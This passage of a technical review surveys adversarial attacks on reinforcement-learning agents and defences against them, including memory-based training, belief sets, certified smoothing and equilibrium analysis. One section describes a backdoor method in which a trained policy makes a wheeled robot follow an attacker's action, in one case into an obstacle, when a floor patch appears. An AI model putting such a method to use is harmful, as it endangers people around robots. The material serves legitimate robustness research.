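The real test also differs from the scenario in which the attacker watches the start of a run and then attacks. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end GPU, and printing and mounting it would take longer. Unless the robot paused, the attacker would have to prepare the patch from an earlier run of the same task. That may be easy with a factory robot that repeats the same task all day.

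The attacker sees only part of the run but has extensive access to the model. Wang and colleagues call the attack gray-box, but it uses the model's attention maps and enough internal information to optimise the patch. For OpenVLA, an attacker could get both by downloading the model. The method doesn't apply to a private model that returns only actions.

### A trigger that reaches only the camera

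Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, so an attacker who puts a picture on the floor changes the camera image but not the range readings. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this limit on the attacker's control in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. They looked at backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a policy that otherwise works normally until a particular trigger appears.

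The attack targeted a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. At each step, its policy receives an 84 by 84 colour image and 36 distances from a LiDAR sensor. The trigger is a patch on the floor that covers 16 by 16 pixels, less than 4% of the image. The attacker trains the policy to respond to the patch with one chosen action, which can be turning left, turning right, driving straight on or stopping. The LiDAR distances remain correct throughout.

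Huang and colleagues argue that a single fixed trigger is unreliable because the same patch can appear with many different LiDAR readings. They use a diffusion model to generate many patches during training, so that the policy learns to react to a whole family of them. They also vary each patch's brightness, size and angle to imitate real camera images. The attacker inserts triggers into only 5% of the training steps, choosing the steps where the outcome differed most from the prediction, because these influence learning most.

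The table shows results on the real robot for policies trained with PPO:

| Training | Reached the goal, no trigger | Followed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – |
| Best earlier backdoor method | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Full new method | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| New method with one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| New method without varied brightness, size and angle | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| New method with randomly chosen training steps | 90.2% | 51.6% |

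A robot trained with TRPO instead of PPO followed the trigger in 76.3% of trials. Using triggers in 15% of the training steps raised the attack's success on the PPO policy to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of normal runs, which an owner might notice. Huang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran for these percentages, so small differences may mean little.

The drop to 43.4% with a fixed patch fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it. In the real test, the full method also puts a single printed patch on the floor. The two methods differ in the variety of patches used during training, and that variety could help simply because a printed patch never looks quite the same through a moving camera. To isolate the LiDAR's effect, the experimenters would have to vary its readings while keeping the image the same, or compare the attack with one that controls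 both sensors, and they did neither.

The attacker also has more power during training than Huang and colleagues suggest. They describe someone who can only insert triggers into a small part of the training data, but their procedure continues training a finished policy with an added loss, which pulls the robot's speed and turning rate toward the attacker's target whenever the trigger is present. Someone who could only tamper with stored images couldn't add that loss, so the results apply more directly to a dishonest supplier who trains the policy and sells it.

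In one demonstration, the trigger patch made the robot drive straight into an obstacle while its LiDAR was measuring the distance correctly. A second, accurate sensor therefore offers little protection if the same compromised policy controls how its readings are used. A separate emergency stop that read the LiDAR directly would not depend on what the policy had learned about the patch, although it wouldn't prevent a wrong turn on open floor.

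## 2021 to 2026: memory and belief as defences

An agent can sometimes protect itself from a tampered sensor by remembering what happened earlier. Suppose the world starts in state 1 and alternates between two states, whatever the agent does. Action 1 earns 1 point in state 1, action 2 earns 1 point in state 2, and any other choice earns nothing. At every step, the attacker can make the sensor report either state.

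For an agent without memory, let $x$ be the probability of action 1 after a report of state 1, and $y$ the same probability after a report of state 2. In each state, the attacker sends whichever report makes the right action less likely. Over two steps, the agent expects

$$\min(x,y)+\big(1-\max(x,y)\big)\le 1$$

out of a possible 2 points, so it can guarantee only half the reward. (With discounting, the best guarantee is a share of $1/(1+\gamma)$, or 50.3% at $\gamma=0.99$.) An agent that counts its steps takes action 1 on odd steps and action 2 on even ones. It earns everything and never needs the sensor.

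Counting works only while the state changes predictably. If the state switches with probability 0.9 at each step, the count is right with probability $(1+0.8^t)/2$ after $t$ steps, which is 90% after one step, 66% after five and 55% after ten. A single trustworthy reading would correct the count, but an attacker who always reports state 1 never provides one. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* describes a variant with a third state that the attacker can't disguise and that always leads to state 1. An agent that remembers just having been in the third state knows it is now in state 1, whatever the sensor reports.

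### Training against a learned attacker

Most agents have to learn what to remember. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced a training method for this in 2021, called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The paper started with a small grid on which the attacker could report the agent's position as any cell next to the true one. Under this attack, the normally optimal policy kept running into a trap and never reached its goal. Holding the attacker fixed made the agent's task an ordinary POMDP, and a standard POMDP solver then found a policy that earned almost the full reward with only eight internal memory states. But the solver was given an exact model of the attacker, and the attacker did not adapt to the new policy.

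ATLA lets both sides adapt during training:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, run the agent on the attacker's false observations, and update the agent to earn more.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run it again, and update the attacker to make the agent earn less.
3. Repeat.

Both sides learn with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. The agent learns from the false observations throughout training. It performed worse when the designers trained its policy and its estimates of future reward on the true states, although designers of teams often train such estimates on the hidden state.

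They tested ATLA on four simulated walking robots and compared feedforward policies, which have no memory, with recurrent ones. For each method they trained 21 agents, attacked each one in six ways, and reported the agent with the median robustness. The table gives that agent's average reward under the most damaging attack. The penalty in the last column discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small changes in its input.

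| Robot | PPO, feedforward | PPO, recurrent | ATLA, feedforward | ATLA, recurrent | ATLA, recurrent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory did little for agents trained without an attacker, and on HalfCheetah the recurrent agent did slightly worse than the feedforward one. When agents were trained against an attacker with ATLA, recurrent policies did better than feedforward ones on all four robots. The gain was largest on Walker2d, at about 1,000 points. On HalfCheetah it was 315 points, which could be due to chance because rewards varied widely between runs.

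On Ant and HalfCheetah, adding the penalty raised the reward far more than adding memory did. The main comparison does not include a feedforward policy trained with both ATLA and the penalty, so it is unclear how much the combined method depends on memory.

The recurrent ATLA policy was more robust, but it scored lower without an attack, earning 5,766 on HalfCheetah compared with 7,117 for the ordinary feedforward policy. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to learn alongside the agent. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* calls alternating training computationally prohibitive for large tasks such as Atari games played from raw pixels. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* reports that a later variant of ATLA needed 2 million training frames on HalfCheetah, while two methods that don't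 train against an attacker needed less than 40% of that.

Each of the four robots receives between 11 and 111 numbers, which the designers treat as the full state, so the robots need memory only to deal with the attack. A robot with a 5 by 5 window would also need memory to keep track of cells it can no longer see.

### Keeping a set of possible states

A recurrent policy doesn't show what it believes about the true state. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, from 2024, tracks this explicitly. Its belief is a set $M_t$ of states that the agent could be in, without any probabilities attached. Let $B(\tilde s)$ be the set of states close enough to the report $\tilde s$ for the attacker to have disguised them as $\tilde s$. The agent starts with $M_0=B(\tilde s_0)$ and updates the set after each action and report:

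$$M_{t+1}=\big\{s' : T(s,a_t,s')>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\big\}\cap B(\tilde s_{t+1}).$$

The first part contains every state the agent could have reached with its last action. The intersection keeps only those that fit the new report.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells, and the attacker can shift its reported position by at most one cell. A report of cell 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. After it moves one cell to the right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If the next report is again cell 5, only 5 and 6 remain possible. After another move right and a third report of cell 5, the robot must be in cell 6. If the attacker instead reports cells 5, 6 and 7 in turn, the set of possible cells moves with the robot but never shrinks. The robot therefore cannot detect a false view that fits its movements, as with the undetectable attacks of the previous years.

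In the alternating world, the attacker can disguise either state as the other, so a set of possible states that starts from the first report contains both and never shrinks. An agent that knows the starting state can begin with that state alone. The set then always contains exactly one state, and updating it tracks the state just as counting steps would.

The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case:

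$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the future reward of action $a$ in state $s$. It uses the same rule during training, in the target from which $Q$ learns. Earlier robust versions of DQN learned to act from true states, and their designers then deployed them on false ones.

Leaving out probabilities can reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier one-step example, the world was in state 1 with probability 0.8, and always taking action 1 earned 0.8 on average. If the set contains both states, each action earns 0 in its worst case, so the pessimistic rule does not favour action 1.

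The designers proved a limit on how much reward the pessimistic policy gives up compared with the best policy in an attack-free world. It has the form

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ grows with the attacker's budget, the number of states, and how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to a nearby one. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is 19,900, so the limit is of little practical use for large tasks.

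Computing the exact set is also impractical in large tasks. For tasks with short numerical inputs, the designers therefore used a recurrent network that keeps many weighted guesses, or particles, and turns each into a predicted state. They trained it beforehand on runs in which the agent and the attacker acted at random. The predicted states replace $M_t$, but the true state may not be among them.

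They tested this version, called BP-DQN, in a continuous grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. The table gives average rewards over ten runs at the larger of two budgets. The PA-AD attack uses reinforcement learning to look for the most damaging perturbations.

| Victim | No attack | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 157 | −53 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63 | −63 |
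| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 177 |

The designers also tested the two parts separately under PGD. An agent that used the pessimistic rule with random states near the report scored −71. An ordinary DQN agent that acted on one predicted state scored 46. An agent that combined both parts scored 176, which suggests that pessimism helps only when the agent can narrow down the possible states. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that using history protects an agent.

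For Atari games, they instead used DP-DQN, one of the defences that SHIFT later defeated. Adding noise to every pixel usually produces an image that could never occur in the game. DP-DQN adds a little more noise and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into several plausible clean images, which serve as $M_t$. Its designers describe it as cleaning up the current input without keeping a record of earlier ones.

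With a budget of 15/255, DP-DQN scored 19.3 in Pong under PA-AD, where the maximum is 21, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost nearly every point. The diffusion model alone scored 18.8, so the pessimistic rule contributed little. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a road, DP-DQN scored 28.8 and SA-DQN scored 0. WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 because it had learned to keep moving forward whatever it saw.

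DP-DQN loses some reward when there is no attack, scoring 28.8 in Freeway compared with 34 for plain DQN. The diffusion model also slows the agent during play, but a model that needs fewer steps reduced the delay and did about as well in most tests. The designers say DP-DQN takes about as much computation to train as SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, but the agent needs access to an environment without an attacker during training.

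Before the attack, the agent in the grid world received its full state and the Atari agents received whole screens. For the four robots on the 8 by 8 board, $M_t$ would have to cover possible maps as well as the positions and goals of robots out of sight. From one robot's point of view, the other three each have five possible moves, so one possible state could lead to as many as 125 new ones at each step.

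### Guessing which state the attacker would disguise

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* also appeared in 2024. Its method assigns probabilities to the possible states, based on which of them an attacker would most want to disguise as the reported one. Suppose the agent receives a report $s_o$ and has belief $b$ about the true state. The adversarial counterfactual error is

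$$V(s_o)-U(b),$$

where $V(s_o)$ is the reward that the agent's policy would earn if the report were true and there were no attacker, and $U(b)$ is what the same policy earns under attack, given the belief. A large error means that the situation is much worse than it appears.

The exact error requires a model of the world, so the method minimises a substitute that adds up the differences in immediate reward:

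$$\delta(s_o,b)=R(s_o,a)-\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big].$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, and $s_o'$ and $b'$ are the next report and belief. The substitute differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the policy's highest possible value without an attack and $\Xi$ measures how far the attack can change the distribution of what the agent sees next. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100, which makes the bound $9{,}900\,\Xi$. The true error is at most 100, so the bound is then informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. In a world without randomness, $\Xi$ can easily equal 1, because two slightly different next states count as completely different. A second version of the proof avoids this problem by taking the distance between states into account.

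To form its belief, the method considers the states within the attacker's budget of the report. For each candidate $s$, it runs 50 steps of PGD to find $\nu(s)$, the report that would change the policy's action probabilities most if $s$ were the true state. It then computes

$$z(s)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)},\qquad b(s)=\frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{z(s')}}.$$

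The score $z(s)$ compares how much the actual report would change action probabilities in state $s$ with how much the strongest report would change them. If a much stronger report was available in state $s$, the attacker would probably have used it, so $s$ gets a low score.

Suppose only two states are possible, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the belief assigns them probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. If the policy's next action looks harmless in the reported state but would lose 20 points in the more likely of the two possible states, the immediate error is $0.69\times20=13.8$ points.

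This belief is always vague. If PGD finds the strongest disguise, no score is above 1, so no candidate can be more than $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as another. With two candidates, neither can have a probability above 73%. The formula also gives the reported state the lowest possible score, since telling the truth would change nothing. This in effect treats the attacker as lying. The formula doesn't account for how common each state is or what the agent saw earlier. The paper describes a version that includes several past observations and takes more computation, but its main results use only the current one.

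The agent learns with PPO, which normally favours actions in proportion to their advantage $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. The method replaces the advantage with $\hat A_t-\lambda\hat\delta_t$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids situations that may be worse than they look. The method also has a DQN variant.

The table compares A3B, the paper's method, with Protected, which Liu, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (2024). Protected uses a history of observations and prepares several policies, then adjusts how often it uses each one over 800 complete runs against the attacker. The attacked scores are for the PA-AD attack, and those for A3B and PPO are averages over five trained policies.

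| Robot | PPO, no attack | A3B, no attack | PPO | A3B | Protected, no adjustment | Protected, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | 5,538 | −388 | 4,478 | 2,331 | 4,411 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 5,341 | 427 | 4,931 | 4,480 | 5,803 |
| Hopper | 4,128 | 3,766 | 167 | 2,580 | 2,210 | 2,896 |
| Ant | 5,620 | 5,580 | −121 | 3,205 | 3,103 | 4,312 |

A3B did better than Protected on all four robots when Protected could not adjust. When it could adjust, Protected had the highest score on three of the four. Adjusting takes hundreds of practice runs against a real attacker. The paper points out that this is a serious disadvantage for a self-driving car, but it may be acceptable for a robot whose failures do little damage.

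A3B lost little reward when there was no attack, even though it assumes that an attacker is falsifying its observations. Most of its computation happens during training, when it has to run PGD for every candidate state it samples and look up the reward that the action would have earned there. After training, the PPO version runs only the policy network and doesn't compute the belief.

The paper also tests A3B on Atari games and simulated highway driving, and it treats every task as fully observed before the attack. Its results therefore support reasoning about the attacker's likely choices, but provide little evidence about the value of memory or about agents with a local view.

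### False observations that stay in memory

Memory can also preserve the effects of an attack, as the set-based belief shows. The robot in the row is in cell 5 and correctly believes that it is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves right to cell 6, and the set becomes 5, 6 and 7. The attacker then exceeds the assumed budget once and reports cell 8. Only cell 7 fits both the set and the report, so the robot is certain that it is in cell 7. Even if every later report is true, each will be one cell from where the robot believes it is, which the update accepts. The robot therefore stays wrong by one cell for as long as it keeps moving right, whereas an agent without memory would have recovered at the next step.

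Learned memories usually forget gradually, which limits the damage from a single error but not from repeated ones. Consider a memory that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds the new input:

$$h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+o_t .$$

An input error of size $d$ at a single step shrinks to $0.35\,d$ after ten steps. The same error at every step builds up to $10\,d$. If the error changes sign at each step, the accumulated error settles at a size of about $0.53\,d$. The earlier results for fixed and frame-by-frame noise on DreamerV3 fit this pattern.

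World-model agents such as DreamerV3 have an encoder that turns observations into an internal state, a model that predicts how this state will change, and a policy that uses it to choose actions. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how to attack these agents by changing only the images they receive. An altered image distorts the internal state, and the prediction model then carries the distortion into later steps.

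The damage an attack does depends heavily on its settings, and testing each setting requires complete runs. Guo and colleagues therefore automated the search for effective settings. Their program chooses among five kinds of attack and sets the attack budget, the number of optimisation steps and the number of restarts. It starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour, tries them in a few runs that take little compute, and adjusts the most promising ones. It scores each attack mainly by how much reward the victim loses and how erratic the victim's actions become, and deducts points for long running times and inconsistent results.

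On 26 Atari games, the search raised DreamerV3's normalised loss of reward to 1.034, from 0.497 with a baseline search. On 20 simulated control tasks, it raised the loss from 0.319 to 0.682. The loss roughly doubled in both cases with the same victims, so a defence can look much stronger than it is if its designers tune the attack poorly. This is a reason for caution about the defences described above.

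These results don't show that memory makes an agent more vulnerable, because all of the victims were world-model agents. Testing that would require attacking similar agents with and without memory on the same tasks. The question matters less in practice for many agents with a local view, because they need memory to do their job even without an attack.

### When the attacker remembers too

The tests so far do not show how well an agent with memory could do against an attacker who also uses the full history. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (September 2026) treats this as a game in which the attacker knows the true state and everything that has happened, while the agent knows only its own actions and the reports it has received.

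The 2026 paper proves that, even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. It uses the three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, in which always taking action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, while choosing by coin toss earns 50 from every state. A policy that is best from every state would therefore have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1.

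The proof shows that no policy can do both:

1. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and the attacker reports the truth. Action 1 earns nothing there and leaves the agent in state 1, so the agent must try action 2 at some point.
2. Until then, it has received nothing but reports of state 1 and has always taken action 1.
3. Now suppose the agent starts in state 3. The attacker is allowed to report state 1 there, and does so at every step.
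4. Action 1 keeps the agent in state 3, so its history is exactly the same as before, and it tries action 2 at the same moment.
5. In state 3 this earns 0 instead of 1, so the agent ends up with less than 100.

The agent can't avoid the loss by waiting a very long time. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ it has to try action 2 by the 69th step to have any chance of earning 50 from state 1.

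Once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The agent's policy in this equilibrium also has the best guaranteed reward. For a game with a limited number of steps, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, because each side has finitely many complete plans and can choose among them at random. The proof for endless games uses increasingly long finite games, with discounting making the remaining rewards negligible.

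To compute an equilibrium, the paper turns the SA-MDP into a kind of game for which a solver already exists, where one player sees everything and the other sees only part. That solver expects both players to move at the same time, while in an SA-MDP the attacker reports first and the agent then acts. The conversion splits each step in two. In the first half, the attacker chooses a report and the agent has only a dummy move. In the second half, the agent chooses its action and the attacker has only a dummy move. Each half-step has a discount factor of $\sqrt\gamma$, and the reward in the second half is divided by $\sqrt\gamma$, so that step $t$ contributes

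$$(\sqrt\gamma)^{2t+1}\,\frac{R(s_t,a_t)}{\sqrt\gamma}=\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t),$$

exactly as before. Every policy in one game corresponds to one policy in the other and earns the same reward, so an equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of the old one.

The solver, adapted from work by Horák and colleagues (2023), keeps lower and upper bounds on the value of the game for each belief. It explores the beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters most and stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough. The lower bound comes with a policy that guarantees the agent at least that much reward against any permitted attack. The agent can follow this policy using only its own actions and the reports it has received. It doesn't have to know the attacker's rule, which it would need to compute a correct belief.

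In one small game, memory helps only the attacker. The agent takes action A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or action B, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. It then receives a report of the state and acts once more. The best final action earns 2 points in state 2 and 0 in the others, so without an attack the agent would earn 1 point on average. The attacker may report the true state, or it may report state 1 as 2, state 2 as 3, and state 3 as 1.

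An attacker that remembers the agent's first action can make the two possible states look identical. It reports state 3 after A and state 2 after B, whichever of the two states is the true one. The agent's average reward is then at most 0. An attacker without memory has to treat state 2 the same way after either action. Its best choice is to report state 2 truthfully half the time, which leaves the agent with an average of 0.25.

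The paper's test on Freeway gave the opposite result. The agent made 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's normal start, it could play perfectly by following a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, so no attack could hurt it. WocaR-DQN had already shown that an agent can do fairly well in Freeway by moving forward regardless of what is on the screen. To make the agent rely on the screen, the experimenters found two starting situations similar enough for the attacker to disguise one as the other, and started the agent in one of them at random with equal probability.

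| Who uses history | Value for the agent |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Agent and attacker | 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.759 |

When both sides had memory, the agent recovered about 59% of the value it lost when neither side had memory. The paper's explanation is that the agent could detect manipulation. The value without memory is approximate, and the test covered only one specially chosen pair of starts and 360 frames of play.

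The Freeway game took only about two seconds to solve because the experimenters could merge many situations that lead to the same outcomes. Randomly generated games with four actions per step were much harder. Games of depth 6 took 1.5 seconds on average, and those of depth 8 took 52 seconds. A game of depth 10, with 3.1 million states, took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 GB of memory. A full 64-step run on the robots' board is far beyond the exact method. The paper suggests approximate solvers for larger problems, but these would lose the guarantee.

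The conversion also assumes that an observation the attacker hasn't altered would reveal the whole state. Extending it to an agent that sees only a local window looks possible, since the solver already handles observations that differ from states. The agent would have to consider more possible states behind each observation, and nobody has measured how much harder that makes the game.

Games in which an attacker falsifies several agents' observations may have neither an optimal joint policy nor a robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better under the worst attack by changing its policy alone. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* attributes this finding to *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), by Han, Su and colleagues. The 2026 existence proof doesn't settle the matter for teams, because it treats the victim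 as a single player that remembers everything it has observed. In a team of robots that can't share their observations, each robot must decide what to believe without knowing what the others have seen.

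## 2022 to 2026: robust training and certificates for local views

The four robots on the 8 by 8 board have no memory, so they cannot check a false window against earlier ones. Ahmed tried to protect them through training alone, without redesigning the network or filtering its input. The attacker again uses FGSM or PGD on all 75 inputs of every robot.

Zhang and colleagues found that defending agents by simply adding attacked observations to the training data made training unstable in most tasks or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on Pong that raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5, where a perfect score is 21.

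### Training the robots under attack

Ahmed starts from a plain policy trained with PPO and continues training it with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}(\tilde o)+0.8\,R_{\text{smooth}}+\kappa\,R_{\text{SA}} .$$

- $\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}(\tilde o)$ is the usual PPO loss, with attacked windows replacing about 30% of the true ones. The attacks have a budget of 0.15.
- $R_{\text{SA}}$ is the penalty that Zhang and colleagues designed for the SA-MDP. It is the largest KL divergence between the robot's action probabilities on the true window and on any window within the budget. Five steps of PGD approximate the maximum.
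- $R_{\text{smooth}}$ is the same divergence for a random change of up to 0.08 per input, which needs no search.
- $\kappa$ is zero for the first 5% of training and then rises to 0.8, so that the robots get used to the task before the penalty takes full effect.

A small divergence limits how much probability an attacker can shift, but Zhang and colleagues' bound on the lost reward is very loose here too, so the penalty comes with no useful guarantee. With Ahmed's discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for a shift of 0.1 is a loss of 76 points, but a robot can earn at most 20.

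Ahmed computes the training attacks against a frozen copy of the plain policy. When the attacks were computed against the changing policy instead, the robots soon took nearly the same action every time they saw a given window, and stopped exploring. The robots act on true windows while collecting experience, and the attacks alter those windows only when the network learns from that experience. The robots learn to repeat a good action despite a false window, but they don't experience what happens after a false window causes a wrong action. In ATLA, by contrast, the agent acts on false observations throughout training.

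Finally, Ahmed tests the current version of the policy every four training rounds against FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20, with eight episodes for each combination, and keeps the version with the highest average success. Choosing by success without an attack usually picked an earlier, more fragile version. Ahmed doesn't report results for the plain policy with the same selection method, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of version.

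### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

The second training method adds a term based on randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed for classifiers. For a robot, the network receives many copies of the window, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the robot takes the action the network chooses most often.

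Suppose that a share $p$ of the copies votes for "right". An attacker who changes the window by a Euclidean length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight toward the region where the network prefers another action, and the share for "right" falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Right" keeps its majority as long as

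$$r<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The certified radius $R$ is about 0.14 when $\sigma=0.1$ and the winning action gets 92% of the votes. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some network with the same shares would change its action just beyond $R$.

*MACER* (2020) turned this radius into a training loss for classifiers. Ahmed's version penalises the policy whenever the radius is below 0.20, a radius that requires about 98% of the votes at $\sigma=0.1$. The penalty has a small weight because a large one made the policy nearly deterministic and stopped exploration. As written, Ahmed's formula counts votes among four noisy copies. A small change to the network usually leaves this count unchanged, so the penalty would provide no gradient for training. The code presumably uses the action probabilities instead.

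### What the training achieved

Ahmed tested each policy in 21 attack settings: FGSM and PGD at five budgets each, and 11 kinds of random disturbance. Each setting had 30 episodes, so every percentage is a share of 120 robots.

| Training | Success without an attack | Average over 21 settings | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
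| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training, then radius term during further training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Radius term alone, applied afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adversarial training, radius term applied afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

In the worst setting, 3 of 120 robots with the plain policy reached their goals, compared with 71 after adversarial training. That gap is too large to be sampling error, but each policy comes from a single training run.

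The benefit of the radius term is much less certain. Ahmed repeated this last stage three times, and the worst-case results were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, all better than 59.2%. But the stage also gave the robots 50,000 more training steps, a larger share of attacked windows and a stronger incentive to explore. Ahmed didn't run the same stage without the radius term, so any of these changes could explain the gain.

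The radius barely changed, rising from 0.139 to 0.141, and varied by 0.016 between the three runs. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER training can increase the radius by 10% to 20% for image classifiers. If the term had worked as intended here, the radius should have grown noticeably. Ahmed also reports an average gain of 2.4 percentage points over the 21 settings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval comes from resampling the attack settings and doesn't account for variation between adversarial training runs.

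### Smoothing a policy after training

Adding the radius term after the policy was trained produced the largest radii but the worst robot performance. In this variant, a student network learns from the windows that the finished policy, its teacher, visited, with the radius term as its loss. The student then steers the robots itself.

Ahmed attributes the failure to a mismatch between the windows the student saw in training and those it sees in use. The student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the recorded windows, but a single different move can take a robot to a place the teacher never visited, where the student has learned nothing. If the student made such a move in 1% of steps, 47% of 64-step runs would contain at least one. When the radius term is part of ordinary training, the robots encounter the results of their own mistakes and learn from them.

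The mean radius did not reveal the problem because it doesn't measure whether the action is good. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the usual definition for classifiers, which counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero. The board has no list of right answers, so when a robot consistently chooses a useless action under noise, the radius still counts in full. Ahmed's test used 500 noisy copies and allowed an error rate of 0.1%. Even if all 500 copies led to the same action, the test could certify a radius of only 0.22, so the student's average of 0.207 means that noise hardly ever changed its actions.

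The loss of success came from the way the student learned, since robustness to small changes doesn't have to reduce the robots' success on this board. Any two true windows differ by a full 1 in at least one input, so a policy could keep its action fixed within a radius of just under 0.5 around every true window and still respond correctly to each of them.

### One FGSM step against ten PGD steps

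Ten PGD steps should do at least about as much harm as the single FGSM step at a budget of 0.20 that Ahmed blames for the 2.5%. They did far less:

| Training | PGD at budget 0.20 | PGD at budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial training | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| With the radius term | 82.5% | 75.8% |

These are the lowest success rates over five random starts. At a budget of 0.20, adversarial training saved 8 more robots out of 120 than plain PPO, and the radius term saved another 4. The large improvement in the first results table therefore depends on FGSM. Extra random starts lowered success by 3 to 8 points, so a gain of 10 points is only slightly larger than their effect, although Ahmed argues that the total gains of 10 and 33 points are an order of magnitude larger.

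One possible explanation is that the attack's loss rewards any change of action, harmful or not. A robot that has no memory and always takes its top-rated action will respond to the same window in the same way. FGSM also produces the same perturbation for that window each time, so the robot might step back and forth between two cells until the run ends. PGD starts from a random perturbation, which may vary the wrong action enough to break the loop.

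The students that learned from recorded windows did better on average under the 21 disturbances than without any, which fits the idea that they often got stuck and noise sometimes freed them. Ahmed also shows one run in which three of four robots failed to reach their goals under FGSM, but a single run can't confirm a success rate of 2.5%. Another possibility is a mistake in one of the attacks.

A better test would start PGD from the FGSM perturbation as well as from random ones, and keep the result with the highest loss at each time step. Ahmed instead ran all 30 episodes with each random start and reported the worst total. If the stronger search still did less harm than FGSM, the problem would be the loss, and the attacker should choose harmful actions first, as the attacks on StarCraft teams do.

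### Filtered inputs and flipped cells

Rounding the inputs would remove all these gradient attacks, but other filters are less certain to work. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025), Mohan, Rößle and colleagues tested three filters on a simulated car whose input has 25 numbers. One adds a little random noise, and the other two reconstruct the input from patterns learned in normal driving. On a highway, averaging the filters' outputs reduced the collision rate under FGSM from 0.50 to 0.09. The rate without an attack was 0.03. But the attacker computed its perturbation without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knew about them could include them in the gradient, and the car might then do much worse.

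On a binary map, a more realistic attacker would flip whole cells, for example to report a wall where the floor is free or to hide another robot. Ahmed's salt-and-pepper noise flips inputs at random, so it doesn't test an attacker who chooses which ones to flip. A targeted test would take little compute, because there are only 75 ways to flip one input and 2,775 ways to flip two. Running the small network on all of them would find every such flip that changes the robot's action. If none did, the test would also prove that the action is safe from flips of one or two inputs, without any noise or voting.

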